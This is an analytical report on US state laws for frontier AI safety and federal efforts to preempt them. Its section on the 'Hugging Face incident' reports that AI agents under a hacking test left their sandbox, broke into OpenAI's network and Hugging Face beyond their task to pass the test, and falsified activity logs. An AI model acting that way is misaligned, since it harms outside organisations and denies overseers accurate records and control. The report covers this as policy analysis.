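The June bill would also have required developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. These were the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of safety controls and unauthorised use of a model, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have read the safety protocol with almost no redactions, asked a court to stop a violation, and sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But the bill lacked SB 1047's yearly audits, shutdown requirement and whistleblower protections.

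### What Hochul changed

Hochul used nearly all the time she had to consider the RAISE Act, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole text with a near copy of SB 53. The two sides appeared to reach a stalemate before legislators won a few additions. Hochul then signed the June text on the condition that the legislature would replace it. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

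The final version of the RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no longer bans unreasonably risky deployments or requires developers to record their tests so that others can repeat them. The maximum penalties fell by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) attribute the lower penalties to Hochul's negotiations. They also credit her with a clause that lets companies argue that someone else caused the harm, but the June bill already contained a very similar one.

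Legislators kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, although some parties had pushed for California's 15 days. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. However, the final act also uses California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. New York will therefore receive incident reports sooner than California, but those reports will leave out most of the near misses that the June bill covered.

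The largest addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can write rules to carry out the act and may consider further reporting requirements, such as making companies submit their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. SB 53 gives no California agency such broad rulemaking power. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert from the law firm Wiley, describes some of New York's provisions as a marked departure from California's law.

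A large developer must also file a statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement names the developer's major owners and contacts, and must be renewed at least every two years. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The filing only registers the developer, since the act gives the office no power to refuse a statement on the grounds that a model seems dangerous. Large developers must also share the cost of running the office, so enforcement may depend less on the state budget.

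New York, like California, can accept an equivalent federal reporting standard, but developers must still send copies of their federal reports to the state. New York's office must approve the schedule for summaries of internal-use risk, whereas California lets developers choose a reasonable schedule. The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, final |
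|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, plus some derivatives | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Above 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Any developer of a covered model | Revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
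| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or, for most other harms, $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion | At least 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Disclosure of any third-party evaluation | None | Disclosure of any third-party evaluation |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
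| Special whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees responsible for safety risks | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outcome | Vetoed | In force since January 1, 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### How far a published plan binds a company

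A sceptical foreign official could object that these laws mostly require companies to publish a plan and follow it. According to SB 53's own findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a company that had written a good one before 2025 might have to change little. The maximum fine for a single violation is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company it can apply to. On this view, legislators merely wrote the industry's existing practices into law, which even an unconcerned legislature could have done.

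In Fearon's terms, SB 53 ties a company's hands by adding legal consequences for breaking its promises. Suppose a developer's framework says that outside experts will test any model that could help someone make a biological weapon before the company releases it. Under a voluntary system, the company could skip the tests when a rival was about to release a better model, and it might suffer only bad publicity. Under SB 53, the attorney general could sue it for breaking its framework, and again if it falsely claimed to have followed it.

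But companies can weaken their own commitments. A developer may rewrite its framework and has 30 days to publish the changes, so SB 53 appears to let it release a model under the new rules before making them public. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since vague commitments are harder to break. New York took a small step to address this by requiring frameworks to describe a company's practices "in detail". Neither law requires an independent audit, so the attorney general may have to rely on whistleblowers or incident reports to discover that a company has ignored its framework.

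The objection also leaves out the duties that go beyond publishing a plan. Employees gained a right to sue for retaliation, and a state agency gained a right to confidential summaries of internal risks, neither of which developers' voluntary frameworks had provided. These duties give officials information that a company might prefer to keep private. They are modest, but they suggest that the legislature wanted to do more than look concerned.

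The California Senate gave final approval to SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, almost the same margin as SB 1047's 30 to 9. Removing the audits and the release ban therefore did little to increase support among senators, but it probably made the bill acceptable to Newsom. The weaker text is better evidence of what the governor would accept than of reduced concern in the legislature.

### What companies and investors said

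Anthropic moved from cautious approval of SB 1047 to clear support for SB 53. Jack Clark, a co-founder, praised the law for balancing safety with innovation but said federal standards remained essential, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

Government Technology reported that OpenAI and Meta were among the largest and most vocal opponents of SB 53. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that the bill would duplicate other state, federal and international requirements. Another critic quoted in the article thought the greatest danger was the precedent of states leading instead of the federal government. That objection would apply to even a very light state law, so it is little evidence of how burdensome SB 53 was.

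After Newsom signed SB 53, a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step" toward balanced regulation. Meta had little to gain by continuing to attack a law it would have to follow, so its praise is weaker evidence of its views than its earlier opposition.

IAPP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for New York's RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. By then she had agreed with legislators to replace the June text with one close to SB 53. Companies already subject to California's law would face fairly small extra costs, so the two companies' support does not show that they would have accepted the original bill. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the agreement because it aligned the two states' rules.

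A super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates, campaigned against Bores, the bill's sponsor, who was running for Congress. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Brockman's funding conflicted with OpenAI's statement. A foreign observer should probably give more weight to the funding, because a statement is easy to make. Bores's position is also more informative than most legislators', since sponsoring the bill brought him wealthy opponents.

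### How the two governors explained their decisions

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, but Newsom (2025) did not use the word "catastrophic" in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*. He wrote instead about critical safety incidents, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. A year earlier, when he vetoed SB 1047, he had agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He thus described the danger more plainly in the veto message than in the signing message, and an official who compared only the two could easily conclude that his concern had fallen.

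Newsom justified SB 53 partly by the absence of national AI safety standards and wrote that California was "pressing the federal government to act". His press office went further, blaming the federal government's "failure" to enact a sensible policy. Newsom also promised to avoid duplicate requirements if Congress adopted standards at least as protective as California's, so he could still support a federal law later.

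Newsom described SB 53 as a possible blueprint for policies "beyond our borders". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* took this to mean other American states. Foreign governments could think the phrase included them too, but Newsom did not offer to work with them.

Newsom was still concerned about local industry. The press release repeated the number of leading AI companies in California that he had cited in his veto message. He had used the figure in 2024 to explain why the state should be careful about regulation, and it now accompanied a claim that regulation and a thriving industry could coexist. Both uses suggest that he would have been reluctant to sign any bill he thought would drive those companies away.

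Hochul's approval memo focused more on the bill's drafting than on AI's dangers. She complained that the June bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and said she had secured standardised criteria for companies' frameworks. When she announced the signing, she presented the law as a benchmark shared with California while the federal government lagged behind. IAPP reported that her office also praised AI's potential to produce life-changing medicines.

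Legislators described the danger much more explicitly. New York's sponsors justified the original bill by citing devastating cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developers' controls, according to Berman and Oberfield. California's statute gives similar examples in its findings. New York's final act copies California's sentence about catastrophic risks but omits the examples.

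Hochul's timing is better evidence of her views than her memo. On December 11, President Trump signed his order threatening states with lawsuits over their AI laws, and she signed the RAISE Act eight days later. She could have avoided a confrontation without a veto, because the bill would have died if she had done nothing by the end of the year. Berman and Oberfield called her signature an apparent act of defiance. Signing was fairly safe, though, because her agreement with legislators had brought New York's law so close to California's that the administration would have had little reason to attack one and spare the other.

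## December 2025 to mid-2026: the White House moves against state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, beside Senator Cruz, whose moratorium had failed that summer. The order could not void state AI laws, so it directed several agencies to use their existing powers against them. A year later, most of the agencies had not finished this work. The only state law the Justice Department is known to have challenged in court concerned discrimination, not catastrophic risk. The White House had more success against a frontier safety bill in Utah, where it only had to persuade Republican legislators.

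### What the order says

In the first section of the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump made three complaints about state laws. He said that fifty sets of rules are hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups, that some states push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some states regulate conduct outside their own borders. The only law he singled out was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". He did not mention catastrophic risk, SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

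Section 2, a single sentence, makes it national policy to sustain American "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Officials must use it to decide which state laws to oppose, but it does not define how much burden is too much, so they have wide discretion.

Section 3 orders the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state laws that conflict with this policy. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

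Section 4 requires the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list must include at least those that make AI models alter truthful outputs and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The disclosure category is the most relevant to the frontier laws, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosure. Courts usually let governments require businesses to publish plain facts about their products, but they are more suspicious of requirements to express an opinion. A developer's assessment of whether its model could help someone build a weapon involves both fact and opinion, so a free speech challenge to these laws would not be frivolous.

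Under Section 5, states with listed laws would lose access to BEAD "non-deployment funds", which pay for things other than building broadband networks. Agencies must also consider attaching similar conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the money.

Section 6 requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet companies, to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Section 7 requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to explain when the federal ban on deceiving consumers preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

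Section 8 orders two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for Congress on preempting state AI laws. The recommendation must not propose preempting state laws on child safety, most laws on data centers and computing infrastructure, or laws on states' own purchases and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). States could not enforce that promise in court, because under Section 9 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

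### What the agencies had done a year later

| Section | Task | Deadline | Latest known position, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Litigation task force | January 10, 2026 | Announced January 9, later merged into a larger body |
| 4 | Commerce list of "onerous" laws | March 11 | Apparently never published |
| 5(a) | BEAD conditions | March 11 | Still missing on September 30 |
| 5(b) | Review of other grants | None | No grant known to have been withheld |
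| 6 | FCC proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |
| 7 | FTC policy statement | March 11 | Draft issued July 1, not final in late November |
| 8 | Recommendation to Congress | None | Published March 20 |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the Commerce list, the BEAD conditions and the FTC statement were all more than a month late. It attributed the delays partly to the difficulty of quickly writing policies that would survive in court. Commerce does not appear to have published its list later in the year. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described the main federal attempts to override state laws as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, and did not mention the Commerce list.

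The missing list has delayed other parts of the order. The FCC's deadline depends on the list, so the commission has not had to start work on a national disclosure standard. If the commission does start, it will probably face a challenge to its authority, because Congress created it to regulate communications and has never clearly given it authority over AI models.

The BEAD conditions also depend on the list. The program had about $21 billion of its $42.45 billion left because the administration had cut the cost of building networks. In September, the Commerce agency that runs BEAD told states they could spend part of this on connecting more homes, but it postponed the rules on other uses. Those rules will also have to identify the states that lose money over their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). The agency said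 it would wait until it had a better estimate of the new construction costs, which could take at least six months (Broadband Breakfast, *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round, Electric Co-ops Want ‘Course Correction’*, 2026).

States therefore don't know which laws would cost them money. This could deter a cautious legislature more than a published list would, since any AI bill might turn out to be "onerous". But without a list, even states with no AI laws have to wait for their money. Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reported that six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, asked the administration to move faster. New Hampshire is waiting for nearly $200 million for non-deployment projects, more than ten times what it received to build networks.

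Illinois and California were the last two states to have their main BEAD plans approved. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, called the delay "unusual and targeted" in a letter to the Commerce secretary. The newspaper also mentioned the executive order as a possible complication. The timing is suspicious because both states had angered the administration on AI, but they had also angered it on many other subjects. California still had SB 53 when Commerce approved all the remaining plans in August, so if the delay was meant to change the state's AI policy, it failed.

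### The FTC's argument about accuracy

On July 1, the FTC voted 2–0 to publish a draft statement and invited comments until July 31. The FTC argues that AI companies have promised users, openly or by implication, that their models try to give accurate answers. A company that secretly trains a model to pursue some other goal, such as correcting what the company sees as historical injustice, may therefore be deceiving its customers. The FTC concludes that a state law does not excuse such deception and that federal law preempts any state requirement to engage in it.

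Under the draft, companies can easily avoid the conflict. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company does not deceive anyone if it tells users clearly and prominently what its model is designed to do. A developer could usually obey the state law, disclose that it had done so, and still comply with federal law. The FTC could reply that full disclosure is impractical and that the state law is still an obstacle to what Congress intended. That argument is weaker, particularly since the FTC concedes that its statute does not expressly preempt state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law.

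Even if courts accepted the FTC's argument, it would hardly affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law dictates a model's answers. A developer might decide in its safety framework that its model should refuse questions about nerve agents, but it would have chosen that safeguard itself and disclosed it by publishing the framework. Disclosure laws mostly support the FTC's stated aim of preventing companies from steering their models in secret.

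### The lawsuits over Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 law would have made companies take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and health care. In April 2026, before the law took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that it would force xAI to change its model's outputs in violation of the First Amendment. Musk had given SB 1047 lukewarm support in 2024, so xAI's opposition to a discrimination law does not necessarily mean that he opposes laws on catastrophic risk.

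The Justice Department joined xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It reasoned that a company can be liable under the law when its system produces unequal results for different races, even by accident, and that the surest way to avoid this is to take race into account. The law also exempted some uses of AI meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, and the department said the state was thus encouraging companies to treat people differently by race.

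This argument does not threaten the frontier laws, which do not divide people into groups. The department also did not use the grounds the executive order had listed first, interstate commerce and preemption by federal regulations. Its lawyers may have doubted the commerce argument, since this case was a good opportunity to test it and a win would have helped them against California and New York. Or they may have thought equal protection suited a discrimination law best.

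No court decided either claim before Colorado changed the law. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people when companies use AI. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

The lawsuits probably sped up Colorado's decision to replace its law, but they were not the only cause. Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once. The replacement did not satisfy the administration. In July, the FTC still used Colorado's law as its main example of one that might be preempted, because it could make developers liable for how their customers use a model.

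The Associated Press wrote in the June article carried by ABC News that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law. This is true of the laws on catastrophic risk. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a federal lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the frontier law that Illinois passed in 2026. In Colorado, however, the Justice Department did go to court, by joining a company's lawsuit instead of starting its own.

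This restraint has several possible explanations. The legal case against disclosure laws is fairly weak, and losing to California would encourage other states. The largest developers have publicly accepted most of these duties, so the government might struggle to find a company willing to call them unbearable. The administration may also have preferred to wait for Congress. A foreign official who read the executive order as an attack on SB 53 in particular would have overestimated how much the government did against that law.

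The litigation task force no longer exists as a separate body. In October, Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI), which took over the old group's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Its main purpose is to coordinate cases against foreign states, criminals and companies that misuse advanced AI. It will also coordinate the department's civil lawsuits, so it can still sue states. But the old task force's only job was to challenge state laws, and none of the six aims described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* mentions them.

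### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, introduced HB 286 for the 2026 session. It would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, as California does, and plans for protecting children who use their chatbots. In February, the White House sent Utah's legislators a memo calling the bill "unfixable". Fiefia withdrew the bill and planned to bring it back.

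Axios reported that the White House intervened in several Republican states to change AI bills it disliked, and called the result an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach". But in its memo on Utah's HB 286, the White House suggested no changes that would make the bill acceptable, although the bill resembled a California law that OpenAI and Meta had come to tolerate. The White House apparently objected to any state regulation of how companies develop frontier models, however light.

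This is hard to learn from a dispute with California, because a federal attack on SB 53 could be ordinary partisan politics. The White House had little to gain from a public quarrel with Republicans in Utah. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, had already opposed both attempts in Congress to block state AI laws, and another fight risked making him and his allies angrier.

Suppose, for illustration, that an administration interested only in fighting Democrats would oppose SB 53 with probability 0.8 and HB 286 with probability 0.1, while one that objected to state regulation of developers would oppose them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. An analyst who started with even odds between these explanations would learn nothing from opposition to SB 53, because it is equally likely under both. Opposition to HB 286 is six times as likely under the second explanation, so it would raise her probability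 for that explanation from 0.50 to 0.86.

The White House may also have had a tactical reason for working hardest against HB 286. It was trying to convince Congress that excessive state regulation came from Democratic states, and a Republican frontier law would have undermined that claim. Even then, its goal would have been to win preemption in Congress, which still suggests that it disliked state regulation rather than Democrats.

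HB 286 also shows why the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of federal opposition. With a memo, the administration can stop a bill before it becomes law, with little effort and without going to court. This is easiest where legislators depend on the president's support. If the tactic works, foreign observers will see few federal lawsuits.

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 despite White House pressure, and Republicans wrote some of them, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press.

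### The framework of March 20, 2026

On March 20, the White House published the recommendation that Section 8 had ordered. Axios described it as more a four-page list of priorities for Congress to develop than a concrete plan. Its most important point for the frontier laws is that states should not be allowed to regulate AI development. The stated reason is that development is inherently interstate and important to foreign policy and national security.

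The White House framework avoided the mistake that defeated Cruz's moratorium by letting states keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, as well as control over their own use of AI. The frontier laws thus lost the protection that these more popular laws had given them in 2025. A Republican senator who cares about child safety can support the framework far more easily than the moratorium, though SB 53 and the RAISE Act would still lose most of their force.

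Development is sometimes hard to distinguish from use. California could argue that SB 53's transparency and incident reports concern products sold to its residents. But the law also requires safety frameworks that cover training and internal use as well, and a court would probably treat that requirement as regulation of development.

The framework is much vaguer about what would replace these laws. It asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the expertise to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers. It opposes creating a new federal AI regulator. Nothing in it would require a company to publish a safety plan, report an incident or protect an employee who warns the government. In preemption terms, it proposes a very low ceiling on development rules. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

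The reference to national security is still a small change from the December order. The administration would have no reason to ask its security agencies to prepare for frontier models if it thought the models were harmless. But it gave up very little by asking, and it proposed no funding or deadlines.

### Why the administration opposes the laws

A foreign government could explain this opposition in at least three ways. The administration may doubt that the risk is real, it may want to control frontier AI itself, or it may accept the risk but care more about staying ahead of China. The right response depends on which explanation is true. If officials don't believe in the danger, other countries have little to negotiate about until those officials change their minds. If they want federal control, Washington may later adopt rules of its own. If they mainly fear China, they might accept limits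 that apply to both the United States and China.

The president has provided the clearest evidence of doubt. After the heads of American AI companies called for slower development in autumn 2026, he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity as a hoax, according to Finance.ua's Ukrainian news report *Білий дім створив робочу групу для вивчення ризиків та можливостей ШІ*. The December order is consistent with this, since it discusses the dangers of regulation and bias at length but never mentions mass casualties. But the state laws cover disasters far smaller than human extinction, and someone who dismisses extinction can still believe that a terrorist might use a chatbot to kill dozens of people. Some officials below the president may also disagree with him, as the framework's passage on security agencies suggests.

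The main evidence that the administration wants the power for itself is what it asked other agencies to do. It told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard, which would make little sense if it thought disclosure was always a bad idea. The FTC proposed to investigate companies that secretly steer their models, and Arnold & Porter warns that any perceived bias could start an inquiry. A government committed to leaving AI companies alone would not have made this threat. The lawyer Matthew Ferraro told Axios that the administration's deregulatory rhetoric "doesn't tell the whole story".

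Yet in the first five months of 2026 the federal government used very little of this power on catastrophic risk. The FCC did nothing, and the White House asked Congress for a light national standard without a new regulator. If the government had been eager to take over the states' work, it would have offered a substitute, which would also have made preemption easier to pass. That explanation became more plausible only with the administration's later safety measures. The first was an order on AI security that the president signed on June 2, which Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes.

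Officials talk most about China and the global AI race. The order says the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and the president has argued that letting states complicate the rules is too risky while China is competing. The FTC's chairman also connected his statement on accuracy to American dominance in AI. This explanation also fits the pressure on Utah, because a Republican law would slow developers as much as a Democratic one.

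It fits the administration's chip policy much less well. In the same month as the executive order, the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had been shipped by then. Advanced chips would help Chinese developers far more than the paperwork required by SB 53 would slow American ones. A government that put the race above everything else would probably not have risked giving them that help, though supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology.

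Commercial interest explains both policies more simply. Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China, and developers and their investors wanted fewer state rules. An administration that sees the growth of American technology companies as a national goal would help all of them and sincerely describe the result as dominance. It could do so whatever it believed about catastrophic risk, so its opposition to state laws is weaker evidence than it first appears that it doesn't believe in that risk.

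Based on the record up to June 2026, the most likely explanation is that senior officials gave little weight to the risk and a great deal to the industry's growth and competition with China. There was much less reason to think they were clearing away state laws to make room for serious federal ones. A foreign government could test this by watching how the White House responded to a danger it could not blame on the states, such as a frontier model that broke into American computer systems. An administration that cared only about growth and competition would keep opposing limits, while one with some concern about the risk would start to want the information that state laws already required.

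## 2026 in the states: more laws, and the first large lawsuit

States kept passing AI laws in 2026 despite the White House's threats, although many of the new laws covered subjects the president's order treated as acceptable. Illinois was the only additional state to enact a law on frontier models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, and California officials decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on older, much more general laws.

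### Whether federal pressure deterred the states

New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts state technology laws every year. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, down from 39 states and 121 laws by the same date in 2025. By the end of 2025, 46 states had enacted 159. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law by July 1, 2026 were still in session, including California, which has since enacted laws on children's use of chatbots and on toys that contain them. That brings the 2026 total to at least 30 states.

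Brennen thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number of states that acted. If it did, Republican states and those with the most broadband money at stake should have held back most, but the evidence for this is weak. By July, 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, against 69 percent of those under full Democratic control. States without a new law had been allotted more BEAD broadband money on average ($921 million, against $742 million), but this difference depends on how California is classified. If California is counted among the states with a new law, those states have about $94 million more on average.

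The legislative calendar also explains some of the fall. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so up to four of the ten missing states may have had no legislature in session for the executive order to deter. Others may have passed the law they wanted in 2025. The order applied to all 50 states, so researchers can't compare threatened states with unthreatened ones.

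The count also leaves out bills that legislators withdrew or never wrote. A Republican frontier AI bill in Utah died after the White House attacked it, but Utah would still count as an active state if it passed an AI law on any other subject.

Federal pressure may have had more influence on what the laws covered. The president's order had asked Congress to leave state laws on child safety and data centers alone, and both subjects were popular in 2026. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, and enacted 14. Republicans controlled eight of the states that passed these or similar laws, and Democrats controlled six. In 2025, only California and New York had passed such laws. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which the order had singled out, nearly disappeared.

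This is what one would expect if legislators were avoiding the president's targets. But Brennen accepts that chatbots and data centers would probably have attracted attention anyway, because parents were worried about their children and households were worried about their electricity bills. States enacted about as many data center laws as the year before (28, compared with 27), but many now restricted the centers instead of offering them tax breaks. Idaho limited where they could buy water for cooling, and Oklahoma required power companies to recover the cost of serving them.

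This is little evidence about the regulation of catastrophic risk, because so few states had tried to regulate it before the order. A foreign official would be badly wrong to treat the 109 laws as a measure of concern about frontier models.

### The first complaint under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Within six weeks, the watchdog group The Midas Project made the first public accusation under it, alleging that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own safety framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

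The dispute was over what the framework required for a model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft SB 53, replied that OpenAI was blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it.

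No court has ruled on the allegation, and the attorney general is not known to have acted on it. But the allegation shows how hard SB 53 is to enforce, because to win such a case the state would have to prove what an unclear promise meant and find out what the company had done before the release. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

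### Illinois adds independent audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, on July 6. Its most important addition to the California model is independent audits, which were in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. A company can comply with SB 53 without using outside evaluators, as long as it discloses that it used none.

An auditor with access to internal records can check whether a company did what its framework promised, so the state does not have to wait for a whistleblower. In the Midas dispute, an auditor could have looked at which safeguards OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and how its staff had understood the wording. Audits do less about the quality of the promises, since an auditor may only confirm that a company followed a weak framework.

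Pritzker took some risk by signing, because Illinois was still waiting for the Commerce Department to approve its main broadband plan. But OpenAI backed the laws in Illinois and New York, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, so Pritzker did not face the opposition that Wiener did in 2024. The right-leaning American Enterprise Institute also now calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for regulating AI. The law is decent evidence that Illinois takes AI risk seriously, but Pritzker gave up less by signing it than the federal threats alone would suggest.

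### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The models worked as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got out of this environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

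Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They apparently expected to find information there that would help them pass the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board that others had set up without permission, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

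State officials discussed the attack at a legislative hearing on August 10. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Most of the events that count as incidents under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack had caused none of these.

SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. This provision fits the incident better, since independent investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke the deception itself, which may not apply here because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nevertheless concluded that the statute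 expressly excludes this kind of test. The state would still have had to find that the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it could reasonably have done so. By reading the law narrowly, the Office of Emergency Services made it easier for a developer not to report the next incident.

SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act would probably have covered the hack, because both required reports of some incidents that hurt nobody. New York's final act uses California's definition, so it will probably have the same gap.

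Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have applied to the incident and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He has a fair point about losing control of models, which opponents dismissed as science fiction in 2024. The incident is much weaker evidence about the risk of mass casualties, since nobody was hurt and Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill, though Khanna still wanted federal regulation. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

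### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for signs that they could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that get around their own developer's security controls.

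A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had warned Newsom that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. In its letter, the company recommended that California avoid duplicating the requirements of the European Union and other democracies. Calvin later alleged that OpenAI had tried to "gut" SB 53 by exempting any company that worked with the federal government on AI evaluations, The Decoder reported. Calvin also claimed that the company had used subpoenas to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied the allegations.

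OpenAI calls its new approach "reverse federalism". Under this approach, states adopt compatible laws on frontier models while Congress is deadlocked, and Congress eventually turns their common features into a national standard. Lehane (2026) used the phrase in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* on July 15, six days before OpenAI announced its role in the hack. The company had therefore accepted state laws before the incident embarrassed it. It then began demanding that the laws cover models before their release.

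Calvin welcomed that demand because policymakers often assume a model can do harm only once the public can use it. He was less impressed by the slogan, writing that it "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". States have often tested policies that Congress later adopted. But the slogan lets OpenAI support state laws while still preferring a single national rule.

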